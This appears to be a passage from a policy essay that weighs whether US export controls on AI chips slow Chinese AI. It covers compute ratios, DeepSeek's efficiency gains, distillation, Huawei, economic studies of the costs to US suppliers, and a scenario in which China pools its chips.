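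The events of November 2026 have made such a divergence more likely. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement against smuggling and remote access, and an end to H200 licences, would double the American advantage in computing power in 2027, from 6:1 to 12:1. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind.

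This argument is reasonable, but its supporters could use it to excuse almost any result by saying the real effect is still to come. They would be more convincing if they committed to a date. If Washington enforces the new rules strictly and Chinese models are still only three to six months behind at the end of 2027, it will be hard to argue that the controls are slowing those models much.

### The argument that they fail or backfire

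Critics of the controls point first to the efficiency of Chinese models. DeepSeek's V3 introduced several methods that made models cheaper to train and run, and its successor R1 performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1 with a fraction of the computing power. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes how this encouraged the view that a country could compete at the frontier without huge numbers of the best chips. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* presents R1 as part of a paradox in which restrictions meant to hold China back encourage innovation there. Kyle Chan, a researcher who testified to Congress in April 2026, said Chinese laboratories concentrate on efficiency because they have less computing power and capital than their American competitors.

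But DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies can use them too. A method that halves everyone's costs leaves a seven-to-one advantage unchanged. CNAS adds that researchers need computing power to run the experiments that produce such methods. Efficiency helps China most when it is following others, because a company that already knows an approach works can skip many failed experiments.

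Chinese developers can also catch up through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. This takes far less computing power than developing the same abilities independently. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Chip controls don't prevent this, but American AI companies are now trying to, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. Their efforts began at about the same time as the remote-access rule, so if Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell which was responsible.

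Critics also say that the controls have given Huawei a protected market. That matters little while Huawei can sell every chip it makes, but assured sales will eventually help it pay for research and encourage its suppliers to invest. In Rhodium Group's scenarios, if Washington enforces the controls strictly, the American advantage in 2030 could be 17 to one if Chinese chip production grows slowly, but only five to one, less than today's, if it grows fast. A control that speeds up Chinese chipmaking enough could therefore leave the United States worse off, which is a good reason to care more about the restrictions on chipmaking machines than about those on chips.

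### What do economic studies show?

*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examined how export controls affected American suppliers. It compared American companies whose Chinese customers had become subject to the controls with companies that had no such customers.

The affected suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including some that the controls did not cover. The study found no sign that the suppliers replaced them with customers in the United States or friendly countries. The suppliers' share prices fell about 2.5% more than market movements would explain, a total loss of $130 billion, and their profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell.

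These results support the common objection that American companies pay for the controls through compliance costs and lost sales. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* makes the same objection. But the study covers many industries and measures the cost to American suppliers, so it cannot show whether Chinese AI has slowed. It is also a poor guide to how the controls affected Nvidia, which lost more Chinese business than almost any other company but had plenty of other customers for its chips.

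### Why a small gap between models does not settle the question

Nobody can run the same kind of study on Chinese AI companies, because the controls affect all of them. The alternative is to guess how good their models would be if they could buy any chip they wanted. The same measured gap could mean that the controls have achieved nothing at the frontier, because Chinese companies would be three months behind anyway, or that the controls have achieved a lot, because those companies would otherwise be level with the American ones or ahead.

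Amazon can buy any chip it likes, but on 3 December its Ergo model was 177 days behind the best closed models, almost twice as far behind as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The comparison is imperfect because Amazon may not have put its greatest effort into a model it was giving away. Still, it suggests that a company's researchers and priorities can matter as much as its access to chips, and that Moonshot might do very well with Amazon's computing power.

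Computing power also matters after a model is finished. Suppose both countries have an equally good model that can do a programmer's job. With seven times as much computing power, the United States can run about seven times as many copies. RAND argues that policymakers should worry less about preventing China from matching American models and more about how many AI workers each country can run. Parrack applies the same reasoning to AI research, where more computing power lets a country run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. If that is right, an advantage in computing power could turn a small lead in models into a larger one.

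Parrack also considers what would happen if China pooled its chips while the American companies kept competing. If the largest American developer had a fifth of the country's computing power and Beijing put all of China's into one project, a seven-to-one national advantage would shrink to a 1.4-to-one lead for that developer over the Chinese project. Beijing would have to take chips from companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, which need them to serve customers, and link data centres hundreds of kilometres apart. It would probably do that only if it thought the result was worth crippling its AI industry for a while.
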